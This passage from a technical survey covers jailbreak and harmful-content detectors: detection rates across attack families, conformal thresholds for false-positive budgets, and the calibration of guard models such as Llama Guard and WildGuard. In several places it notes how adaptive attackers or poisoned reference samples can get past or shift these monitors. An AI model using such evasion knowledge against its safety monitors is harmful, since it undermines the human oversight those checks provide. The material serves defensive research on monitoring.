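| Vicuna | 1.1% / 56.3% | 0.9% / 55.9% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the SAA replacements raised detection of SAA from almost zero to 100%, but detection of the other families was six or seven points lower than with the control. On Llama-2, detection of the other families also dropped, but no more than with ordinary replacements, so the drop has little to do with SAA. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell, and detection of the other families fell almost to zero.

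These results are less surprising because MTK's isolation forest reacts to any sequence of ranks that is unusual for a benign prompt, whether the ranks are high or low. SAA prompts have fewer malicious references near them than benign prompts do on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, but more on Mistral. Adding SAA prompts to the bank changes these ranks and can also change the benign scores that determine the threshold for all twelve families.

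Even a few bad entries in the reference data can affect a detector's results. The source of most of the malicious references contained three misformatted entries, which often ranked close to SAA prompts on Llama-2. Across 50 randomly drawn banks, the AUROC for SAA tended to rise with the number of these entries included (rank correlation 0.83). An operator who updates a detector's reference data to cover a new attack therefore needs to reset the threshold and retest every attack family, not only the new one.

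Reporting results by family or source also exposes gaps in SALLIE. With Gemma-3, it caught 71% of attacks delivered through images overall, including 99% of the prompt injections from one benchmark but none of the 140 from another.

### Limits of the test

ToxicChat and WildChat only approximate the traffic of a particular service, and the benign labels on WildChat prompts came from an automatic system. The four chat models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Some families are also small. One has only 19 prompts, so a single prompt changes its TPR by about five percentage points, yet it counts as much in the averages as a family with 500.

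The comparison with MTK's published results is also inexact. According to Tehabsim and colleagues, the original evaluation also used ToxicChat prompts, but the released code for language models leaves out the step that sets the threshold. The high false-positive rates therefore show the effect of setting MTK's threshold on Dolly, and do not prove that MTK's main results were wrong.

A missed jailbreak also does not necessarily lead to a harmful answer, because the TPR counts attack prompts whether or not they would have worked. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 responses that a standard automatic judge had marked as harmful, and only three met a stricter test of whether someone could act on them.

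The test's main limitation for security is that the attackers did not adapt. They submitted published jailbreaks without knowing about the detector, while a determined attacker could search for prompts that get past both the chat model's refusals and the detector. Zhang and colleagues tested attackers with full access to both. At a threshold set for a 5% FPR, HiddenDetect's TPR against these attackers fell to nearly zero on Llama-2 and Vicuna. MTK still caught 85% on Vicuna, although that figure comes from its developers, who also designed the attack.

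## ConformalGuard: setting a threshold from a limited benign sample

A small benign sample can give a misleading threshold even when it comes from the right traffic. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), Bista, Jadhav and colleagues tested a rule that accounts for sample size and puts an upper bound on the average FPR. They tested it on email, with phishing and spam as the harmful class, but it works with any classifier that produces a score.

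The rule comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the ranks of past scores to bound the error rate on new items. Bista and colleagues test how the rule performs when the classifier is a language model, but they present no new theorem.

### The conformal p-value

The operator first fixes the classifier, then scores n benign items that played no part in training it. For a new item x with score s(x), the conformal p-value is:

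p(x) = (1 + number of benign scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

The system flags the item when p(x) ≤ α, where α is the false-positive budget. Suppose nine benign emails score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80. A new email that scores 0.60 has one benign score above it, so its p-value is 2/10, or 0.2. The system flags it under a 20% budget but not under a 10% budget. The p-value describes only where the email ranks among benign ones, not the probability that it is phishing or benign.

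The rule amounts to a fixed threshold. With 2,000 benign emails and a budget of 1%, the system flags anything that scores above the 20th-highest benign score. Cutting off the top 1% of the sample would set the threshold at the 21st-highest score instead. The two thresholds are almost the same, but the conformal one comes with a proof about the FPR.

The proof needs the old benign items and the new one to be exchangeable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain that a sequence is exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from the same traffic meet this condition, and so do random draws without replacement from a fixed pool. The proof then takes five steps:

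1. Put the new benign item together with the n old ones, which makes n + 1 scores, and assume for now that no two are equal.
2. Rank the scores from highest to lowest. Because the items are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 places.
3. If the new item is in place r, then r − 1 old scores are higher, so its p-value is r / (n + 1).
4. The system flags the item when r / (n + 1) ≤ α, which means r ≤ α(n + 1). At most α(n + 1) places satisfy this.
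5. Each place has a probability of 1 / (n + 1), so the chance of flagging a benign item is at most α(n + 1) / (n + 1), which equals α.

The proof still holds when scores tie. An old score equal to the new one counts as "at least as high", which can only raise the p-value and so prevent a flag. The proof also holds however inaccurate the classifier is. With a budget of 1%, a classifier that gave random scores would stay within the budget but catch only about 1% of the harmful items.

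The 1 in the numerator counts the new item itself. Without it, an item that outscored the whole sample would have a p-value of zero, and the system would flag it under any budget. But even a benign item has a 1 / (n + 1) chance of outscoring the whole sample. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates note that statisticians often left out the same correction in permutation tests, which compare real data with random reshufflings, until Phipson and Smyth pointed out in 2010 that this could produce far too many false positives.

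### What sample size buys

The smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1). A budget of 1% therefore needs at least 99 benign examples, and a budget of 0.1% needs at least 999. With 98 examples and a budget of 1%, the system would never flag anything.

These minimum sizes are enough for the proof, but the proof describes an average over all the samples that an operator might have drawn. A real operator draws one sample and may then use the resulting threshold for months. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the distribution of the realised FPR across samples, assuming independent examples and no ties:

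realised FPR ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down

With 100 examples and a budget of 1%, ℓ is 1 and the threshold is the highest benign score in the sample. The realised FPR exceeds 2.95% only if all 100 examples fall below the top 2.95% of benign scores. The chance of that is 0.9705 to the power of 100, or 5%. One operator in 20 would therefore get an FPR of about 3% or more, and by the same calculation 37% would get an FPR above 1%.

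Larger samples narrow the spread:

| Benign examples | Budget | Threshold | FPR exceeded in one draw of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | highest benign score | 2.95% |
| 500 | 1% | 5th highest | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10th highest | 1.6% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 20th highest | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100th highest | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | highest | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10th highest | 0.16% |

The relative spread depends roughly on how many benign examples lie above the threshold, so a budget ten times smaller needs a sample ten times larger for the same precision. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, recommend about 1,000 examples for most purposes, a common rule of thumb, but their example uses an error rate of 10%, and the realised rate usually falls between 8% and 12%. At a budget of 0.1%, the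 same sample could easily give an FPR two or three times the budget.

Bista and colleagues also recommend collecting at least 1,000 examples and having people review everything until the operator has them. When they set BERT's threshold on random subsets of their 2,000 benign emails, its FPR averaged 0.6% at every subset size. The standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points for subsets of 100 and 0.2 points for subsets of 1,000. It was zero for all 2,000 only because there is one way to choose the full set.

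#### A bound for one operator's sample

An operator who wants confidence in one particular sample can use a stricter rank, as Tong and colleagues recommend. If δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding the budget, Tong and colleagues show that the sample must satisfy:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, this requires 59 benign examples for a budget of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. At those sizes, the threshold has to be the highest benign score. With 2,000 examples and a budget of 1%, the threshold would move from the 20th-highest score to the 13th-highest, and the average FPR would fall to 0.65%. The stricter threshold would catch fewer harmful items.

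The same arithmetic applies to testing a threshold the operator has already fixed. If the true FPR were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 3,000 independent benign items would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Seeing none therefore gives a 95% upper bound on the FPR of about 0.1%. More generally, the bound is about 3/n when there are no false alarms in n items. A single false alarm among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

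Bates and colleagues also offer adjusted p-values for operators who have not yet chosen a budget. With these, the bound holds for every budget at once, at a stated level of confidence. In their example, with 1,000 benign examples and 90% confidence, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. A budget of 0.1% would therefore require a larger sample.

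#### Repeated examples from one source

These sample sizes refer to independent examples. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) had only 23 independent benign cases for one test of monitors that read the internal states of AI agents. Even a 10% FPR budget requires 29 at 95% confidence, so Gao set no threshold and did not count the resulting FPR of zero as a success.

Several attempts at the same task do not count as independent examples. Messages from the same user are not independent either, so 10,000 messages from 200 users may provide little more evidence than 200 independent messages. Repeated attempts also give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Gao calculates that with an FPR of 5% per attempt, 40% of harmless tasks would trigger at least one alarm over ten independent attempts. If one false alarm is enough to interrupt a conversation, the operator should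 set the false-alarm budget per conversation and use each conversation's highest score.

### Results at a 1% budget

Bista and colleagues assembled 39,935 emails from public collections. Only 29% of the harmful ones were phishing, and the rest were spam. They used three classifiers. One was BERT, a small language model they trained on 26,202 of the emails. The other two were general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) and GPT-4o (2024), which they prompted to give the probability that an email was phishing.

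They set an ordinary threshold on a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails and a conformal threshold on 2,000 other legitimate emails. The test set contained 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 harmful ones:

| Classifier | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: FPR | Recall | Conformal threshold: FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.996 | 0.6% | 0.995 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.938 | 0.8% | 0.875 |
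| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.887 | 0.1% | 0.564 |

All three conformal thresholds stayed within the budget. BERT lost almost no recall with its conformal threshold. In a simulated inbox where 2% of emails were harmful, its false positives fell from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, and its precision rose from 71% to 78%. GPT-4o lost more than a third of its detections with its conformal threshold, and Bista and colleagues say they would reject the model at this budget.

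They also tried two ways of adjusting the scores before setting the ordinary threshold: temperature scaling (see the section on nine guard models) and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to probabilities. Neither changed any of the results for Claude or GPT-4o. Both methods keep the scores in the same order and cannot separate emails with the same score, so the threshold ended up between the same two values.

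This does not explain why Claude's ordinary threshold exceeded the budget so badly. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, because a threshold with a true FPR of 4% would flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, and a budget of 1% allows only 17. Either the validation emails differed from the test emails, or ties were mishandled. For example, suppose 0.5% of legitimate emails score above 0.8 and another 3.5% score exactly 0.8. Flagging scores above 0.8 gives an FPR of 0.5%, but flagging scores of 0.8 or more gives 4%. An ordinary threshold set on the same 2,000 emails, with ties handled properly, would probably have given the same decisions as the conformal one.

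### Why prompted models waste the budget

Claude's eleven scores were all round numbers, such as 0.05, 0.3 and 0.95, with nothing between 0.3 and 0.7. Many emails share each value, so a threshold has to include or exclude all of them together. GPT-4o's ten scores gave the following choices in the range that matters:

| FPR | Recall |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.564 |
| 1.5% | 0.887 |
| 6.7% | 0.953 |

A budget of 1% falls between the first two rows, so the rule selects the first and leaves most of the budget unused. Raising the budget from 0.1% to 1% did not change GPT-4o's results. An operator who could accept an FPR of 1.5% would catch 89% of harmful emails instead of 56%.

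Other models have the same limitation. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, gave only eight distinct confidence values across a standard test of sentiment in film reviews. When asked for a probability, language models give certain numbers far more often than others. According to *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), such scores can rank items surprisingly well but be far too coarse for choosing a threshold.

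#### Averaging several runs

Bista and colleagues obtained finer scores by running GPT-4o with some randomness in its outputs and averaging three runs for each email. Averaging increased the number of distinct scores from 33 for a single random run to 105 and raised recall at the conformal threshold from 0.285 to 0.732, with an FPR of about 0.5% in both cases. The single random run had three times as many distinct scores as the original run without randomness but lower recall (0.285 versus 0.564), because extra values help only if they also separate harmful emails from benign ones.

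Averaging triples the cost of each check. It also does not make an ordinary threshold safe, because the one set on the validation emails still had an FPR of 1.9%. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* found that combining several queries gave the most fine-grained scores but sometimes made strong models less accurate.

Another method, which takes less compute, uses the probabilities the model assigns to each possible number instead of only the number it writes. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* weights the possible confidence values by these probabilities, which turns a handful of scores into a continuous range. This works only if the model's provider makes the probabilities available.

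The system can also use the whole budget by breaking ties at random, flagging some of the emails with a given score and letting the others through. This raised GPT-4o's recall to 0.800 at an average FPR of 1.1%. But 17% of the decisions then depended on a random number, and repeating the procedure with different random numbers changed 7% of them. Bista and colleagues preferred decisions that stay the same when the same email arrives twice.

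### What the bound does not cover

A threshold set only on benign items, conformal or not, does not guarantee any level of recall, so GPT-4o's recall of 0.564 was consistent with the bound. An operator still needs labelled harmful items to find out whether a threshold is worth using.

The average FPR can also be low when the rate for one group is very high. If 1% of a service's benign messages are in Welsh, the system could flag all of them and no other benign messages, and still meet a budget of 1%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend setting a separate threshold for each group that matters. Each group then needs its own benign sample, with at least 99 examples for a budget of 1%.

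The bound applies to each classifier separately, so ten classifiers with a budget of 1% each could together flag up to 10% of benign messages. To keep the total within 1%, the operator could give each classifier a budget of 0.1%, which raises the minimum sample from 99 to 999.

Changes in benign traffic break the assumption of exchangeability. When Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold on legitimate Enron emails and tested it on those from another collection, its FPR was 2.1%, above the 1% budget. With the collections swapped, GPT-4o's FPR reached 1.7%, while Claude stayed within the budget in both tests. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 19% to 20%.

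A weaker bound still holds after such changes. If the total variation distance between the old and new benign traffic (the largest difference in the probability of any event) is ε, the average FPR is at most α + ε. For example, if 5% of benign traffic is of a new kind, a budget of 1% may guarantee only an average FPR of at most 6%. Weighted conformal methods can correct for some changes (see the section on the drift experiment).

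The sample may also be unrepresentative from the start. Bista and colleagues point out that confirmed benign emails come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews or customers' reports, and that each source introduces its own bias. If an operator used only emails that an earlier filter had cleared, the sample would lack the benign emails that look most suspicious, and the threshold would be too low. An attacker who slipped items into the sample could also shift the threshold. Any change to the model or its prompt changes the scores, so the operator then has to score a fresh benign sample and reset the threshold.

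### Whether an ordinary threshold does as well

Bista and colleagues concede that an ordinary threshold chosen with the test labels could give the same decisions as the conformal one, because both are cutoffs on the same ranking of scores. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026) found that ordinary thresholds could do better than conformal ones. They tested software that checks passport photos against 14 requirements, such as open eyes and no sunglasses. For each requirement, the system could accept the photo, reject it or ask for a retake.

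Each method put two cut-offs on the same score, with retakes in between or where the rule ruled out both answers. The conformal method limited the error rate to 10% for compliant photos and to 10% for violations. One ordinary method aimed for a set share of retakes, while the other also minimised costs, counting a missed violation as ten times as bad as a false alarm:

| Method | FPR | Retakes | Violations rejected outright |
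|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a cost for each error | 1.5% | 7.3% | 80% |
| Ordinary, based on confidence | 2.7% | 9.6% | 80% |
| Conformal, separate limit for each class | 3.9% | 10.4% | 88% |

The ordinary methods had lower false-positive rates and requested fewer retakes, but rejected fewer violations outright. The photos were synthetic, and each one used in these comparisons broke exactly one requirement, which made the violations easier to identify than in real photos. The cost-based method failed to find suitable cut-offs in 27 of 70 attempts and used fixed ones instead.

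The comparison is weaker evidence against ConformalGuard than it appears, because the conformal rule for photos also had to limit errors on violations, while ConformalGuard limits only the FPR. On the same benign sample, ConformalGuard's threshold is at most one rank stricter than an ordinary cut-off at the same budget, so adding the bound changes almost nothing.

The main argument for a conformal threshold is that operators have a bound on the error rate before anyone has labelled test data. They can also set an ordinary threshold in advance, but they need labelled results to learn its error rate. In the photo study, the conformal method with separate limits for each class kept the correct answer among the possible ones for 89% to 92% of violations of each requirement, averaged over ten splits of the data, against a target of 90%. With a single limit for both classes, the rate was only 37%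 for one requirement, although the overall rate was on target. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova recommend ordinary thresholds to operators who mainly want few false positives, and the conformal method with separate limits to those who must commit to a miss rate in advance and show auditors how they set it.

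## Nine guard models tested for calibrated confidence

Unlike a threshold set by FPR, the cost rule works only with calibrated scores. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks and found that, in most cases, an operator could not treat the models' scores as probabilities.

### Reading a score from a guard model

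A guard model gives its verdict as a word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Just before writing it, the model computes a number called a logit for every word it could write, and words with higher logits are more probable. Liu and colleagues take the logits of the two verdict words, ignore all the others and turn the pair into a probability:

score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. If the "unsafe" logit is 4 higher than the "safe" logit, the score is 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or about 0.98. If they are equal, it is 0.5. This difference is the logarithm of the score's odds, which statisticians call the logit of the score. Some guard models answer "yes" or "no" instead, but the calculation is the same. The calculation works only when the operator can see the model's logits, which many commercial services hide.

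The score also depends on how the prompt presents the choice. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose models as moderators by asking them to answer A to flag an item or B to let it through. Swapping the letters changed Gemma-2-9B's FPR on one benchmark from 26% to 4%, and the share of harmful items it missed from 6% to 46%. Hu also asked each model to state its confidence from 1 to 10. The stated confidence was closer to the models' accuracy than the probabilities from the logits were, but it was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

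### Expected calibration error

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of the models' confidence. Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own verdict. A score of 0.98 is a confidence of 0.98 in "unsafe", and a score of 0.02 is a confidence of 0.98 in "safe", so confidence never falls below 0.5. When a well-calibrated model gives verdicts with a confidence of 0.8, 80% of them are right.

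To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the researcher sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of items:

ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin / all items) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Suppose 60 of 100 items have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, while the other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.55. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%. Liu and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins and considered an ECE above 10% poor.

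A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. In the example, both points are below the diagonal, at (0.95, 0.80) and (0.60, 0.55). Unlike the ECE, the diagram shows the direction of each error. It needs a histogram of the confidences beside it, because a point for three items looks the same as one for 3,000.

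#### Errors that the average hides

Thresholds for rare harms are often close to 0 or 1, where the ECE is not very informative. If 10 of 1,000 items score above 0.99 and only half of them are harmful, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that range is about 0.49, but it adds only 0.005 to the ECE. The cost rule might also give a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001. Scores this low count as high confidence that an item is safe, so both fall in the top confidence bin, which covers 0.933 to 1. Even an ECE of zero would therefore not show whether a score of 0.01 means one chance in 100 or one in 1,000.

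Calibration errors on harmful and safe verdicts can also cancel out. Suppose a model gives 100 items a harm score of 0.95 and another 100 a score of 0.05. If 90 of the first group are harmful and none of the second, the model is right 190 times out of 200. Its accuracy is 0.95, the same as its confidence in each verdict, so the ECE is zero even though both scores are wrong as probabilities of harm.

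Negative log-likelihood is sensitive to extremely confident errors. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. A wrong verdict adds 2.3 to the sum being averaged at a confidence of 0.9, and 9.2 at a confidence of 0.9999. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, reported ECE and negative log-likelihood for twelve existing guard models. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same ECE, 12.7% and 12.6%, but Llama Guard 4's negative log-likelihood was 1.69 and NemoGuard's was 0.50. Llama Guard 4 was therefore much more confident in some of its mistakes.

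Hu instead calculated the ECE separately for harmful and benign items. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of benign items, had an ECE of 3% on the harmful items and 73% on the benign ones. These figures show where a model makes confident mistakes, but they do not strictly measure calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model could have a nonzero ECE on harmful items alone, because all the harmful items it scored 0.8 would count as correct, rather than 80% of them.

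### How the nine models did

The nine models were three generations of Meta's Llama Guard, two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis, two classifiers from the HarmBench project, MD-Judge and WildGuard. Six of them can judge prompts and all nine can judge responses. The table gives each model's average ECE. The second column leaves out two of the seven prompt benchmarks, because they contain only harmful prompts:

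| Guard model | Prompts, seven sets | Prompts, five mixed sets | Responses, four sets | Jailbreak prompts | Responses to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 19.7% | 22.7% | 69.3% | 30.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 19.2% | 24.0% | 46.2% | 20.8% |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7% | 19.7% | 26.1% | 40.4% | 21.5% |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0% | 15.5% | 19.4% | 54.4% | 12.1% |
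| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.1% | 18.8% | 34.9% | 13.1% |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 28.0% | – | 27.1% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 17.8% | – | 19.8% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4% | – | 12.9% |

Liu and colleagues point out that even the lowest average calibration errors, WildGuard's 14.4% on prompts and MD-Judge's 11.4% on responses, are poor. But harmful-only benchmarks distort the comparison between models, because the right probability for every item is 1 and even a model that is calibrated on mixed traffic will show an error. On the five mixed sets, the models' errors are much closer together, and Aegis Permissive has a lower error than WildGuard.

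#### Overconfidence

Most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90% on the prompts in WildGuardMix, a benchmark with both harmful and benign items. Liu and colleagues describe six of the nine models as overconfident, all except MD-Judge and the two Aegis models.

Most of the Llama Guard models' mistakes were misses. The first Llama Guard flagged only 2.4% of the benign WildGuardMix prompts but missed 61% of the harmful ones. The set had 971 benign and 754 harmful prompts, so about a third of the model's "safe" verdicts were wrong. An operator who read its low scores as probabilities of harm would greatly underestimate how many harmful prompts it missed.

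#### Jailbreaks

The jailbreak test used 602 attack prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and the responses to them. The six models' average ECE on the prompts was 51%, compared with 21% on the ordinary prompt benchmarks. HarmBench's plain requests, where the average was 37%, are a fairer baseline because the benchmark's prompts are meant to draw out harmful answers.

The ECE rose from 9% on plain requests to 46% on jailbreaks for Llama Guard 3, from 6% to 35% for WildGuard, and from 30% to 60% for Llama Guard 2. It hardly changed for the first Llama Guard, which was already very poorly calibrated on plain requests, and it fell by 5 to 10 points for the Aegis models. WildGuard's calibration worsened even though it detected harm well on the jailbreaks, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 92.8%.

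The average ECE on responses to jailbreaks was 20%, about the same as on ordinary responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks move prompts further from the training data than they move responses. The errors were also large for attacks under 200 characters or tokens, so prompt length did not explain them.

#### Which model wrote the response

Liu and colleagues also grouped the responses to jailbreaks by the chat model that wrote them. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 6% on responses from Qwen and 39% on those from Zephyr. Liu and colleagues suggest that guard models trained on one chat model's responses do not generalise well to those of others. But WildGuard was trained on responses from several models, and its ECE still ranged from 9% to 37%.

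Part of this variation is probably noise, since each group had only 33 to 69 responses. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy don't cancel across bins, and small samples make it too high. Hu pooled seven benchmarks of about 200 items each partly for this reason.

Verdicts on a response also depend on the prompt before it. When Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave an average probability of 63% to "safe" after safe prompts but only 16% after unsafe ones. Lek and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models by attaching 250 safe responses first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised the share of flagged responses by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. It made no difference for Google's ShieldGemma, which has a separate template for judging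 responses.

### Rescaling the scores

Retraining a guard model is expensive, so Liu and colleagues tried three ways of adjusting the scores afterwards. Each needs different data.

#### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the score's logit by a number T, the temperature:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−logit / T))

Temperatures above 1 pull scores towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence, while temperatures below 1 push scores away from 0.5. At a temperature of 2, a logit of 4 gives a score of 0.88 instead of 0.98, and a logit of −4 gives 0.12 instead of 0.02. No score crosses 0.5, so verdicts at that threshold don't change. The operator chooses the temperature that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled examples.

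Most of the benchmarks had no spare labelled examples, so Liu and colleagues chose each model's temperature on the 450 prompts of XSTest and used it on every benchmark. The average ECE fell only slightly, from 21.1% to 20.5% on prompts and from 21.3% to 19.8% on responses. Examples from the same dataset as the test prompts worked better. A temperature chosen on just 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data lowered the first Llama Guard's ECE on WildGuardMix prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the XSTest temperature lowered it only to 26.0%.

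The gains in Hu's test were much larger. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0, and rescaling cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 19.8% to 3.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 36.8% to 11.8%. Hu chose each temperature on a random half of the items and tested it on the other half, so the two halves were alike. An operator can expect gains of this size only with labelled examples from the traffic the classifier will score.

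#### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration needs no examples. The operator gives the guard model an empty input, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one verdict as bias. For a real input, the operator then divides each verdict's probability by its probability for the empty input and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Llama Guard 3, for example, gives "safe" a probability of 0.905 when the input is a space. If a prompt's "unsafe" score is 0.2, dividing each label's probability by its probability for the space gives 0.2 / 0.095 = 2.11 for "unsafe" and 0.8 / 0.905 = 0.88 for "safe", so the new "unsafe" score is 2.11 / 2.99, or about 0.70. Unlike temperature scaling, this method can reverse a verdict.

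Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration is the best of the three methods for prompts because it lowered the average ECE of five of the six models. This conclusion depends heavily on the two harmful-only benchmarks, where any method that raises all scores looks good. On the five mixed benchmarks, contextual calibration helped only two of the six models.

WildGuard gives "safe" a probability of 99.5% when the input is a single space, so the correction multiplies the odds of harm by 199 and turns a score of 0.01 into 0.67. This lowered its ECE from 4.4% to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where most are benign.

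#### Batch calibration

Batch calibration replaces the empty input with the average prediction over a batch of unlabelled examples, so a score equal to the batch average becomes 0.5. This is reasonable only if about half of the batch is harmful. On SimpleSafetyTests, batch calibration raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9% because it lowered scores that were rightly high. In live traffic, where nearly everything is benign, it would treat every message with an above-average score as probably harmful.

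These are the average ECEs for the three methods, over six models for prompts and nine for responses:

| Method | Data needed | Prompts, seven sets | Prompts, five mixed sets | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | none | 21.1% | 18.8% | 21.3% |
| Temperature scaling | labelled examples | 20.5% | 17.9% | 19.8% |
| Contextual calibration | none | 21.5% | 20.7% | 26.4% |
| Batch calibration | unlabelled examples | 25.7% | 19.7% | 21.4% |

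#### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling, which also needs labelled examples, multiplies the logit by one number and adds another:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × logit + b)))

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is Platt scaling with the offset b set to zero. Temperature scaling cannot move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so the offset matters when a model leans towards one verdict, as the first Llama Guard does towards "safe". *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case from outside moderation, in which a small model answering exam questions had an ECE of 69%, which temperature scaling reduced to 26% and Platt scaling to 3%.

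Isotonic regression, the rising step function that Bista and colleagues tried, can correct errors of any shape as long as higher scores still mean more risk. But *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) reports that it tends to overfit when labels are scarce. It also merges scores, and in the tests of small models it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to five, while Platt scaling kept them all.

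With suitable data, temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression can calibrate guard models well. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* tested 18 guard models on ten benchmarks and found expected calibration errors between 6% and 28%. The three methods reduced the error to below 2.5% in most cases.

### Why rescaling leaves the ROC curve unchanged

After any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores, such as squaring them, an adjusted threshold gives the same decisions as before. With a temperature of 2, for instance, a threshold of 0.88 flags the same items as a threshold of 0.98 did on the original scores. The TPR and FPR are the same at both thresholds, so the rescaling doesn't change the ROC curve or its area.

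Rescaling therefore does not help an operator who sets the threshold by FPR. It can make things worse if the operator forgets to move the threshold, since a threshold of 0.98 would flag far fewer items after rescaling. Bista and colleagues also note that neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression guarantees any particular FPR.

Temperature scaling helps when an operator sets the threshold with the cost rule. If Llama-3.1-8B gives an item a score of 0.98, the logit is about 4, and dividing it by the temperature of 9 lowers the score to 0.61. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the rule is to flag items with a probability above 0.75, so the operator would flag this item on the raw score but not on the rescaled one.

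### Correcting for prevalence

A score calibrated on balanced data needs Elkan's conversion before it describes live traffic. Lek and colleagues, for example, treat their own guard model's score as a probability of harm on the assumption that harmful and safe items are equally common. For a score s from balanced data, the conversion simplifies to:

live odds of harm = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)

If one request in 1,000 is harmful in live traffic, a score that corresponds to a probability of 50% on balanced data corresponds to odds of 1 to 999, or a probability of about 0.1%. Correcting for this base rate subtracts 6.9 from every logit, which leaves the ranking of requests unchanged.

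An operator can apply the correction to the threshold instead of the scores. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, an operator following the cost rule flags at a live probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The matching odds on balanced data are 999 / 99, or about 10, so the threshold on the uncorrected score is 0.91. If the two errors are equally bad, that threshold is 0.999.

A threshold of 0.999 is hard to justify with benchmark data. By the 3/n bound, a benchmark would need about 3,000 items above the threshold, none of them benign, to show that at most one in 1,000 such items is benign. *Safety-Flag* has only about 1,400 items in total.

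The correction also assumes that harmful and benign items look the same in the benchmark as in live traffic. XSTest's safe prompts are deliberately worded to resemble harmful ones. Ordinary traffic has fewer such prompts, so a high score there is a stronger sign of harm than the formula suggests. Jailbreaks make a low score a weaker sign of safety, because attackers write harmful requests to look safe. Labelling a sample of live messages that score near the threshold shows more directly how often such messages are harmful.

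### Calibration of newer guard models

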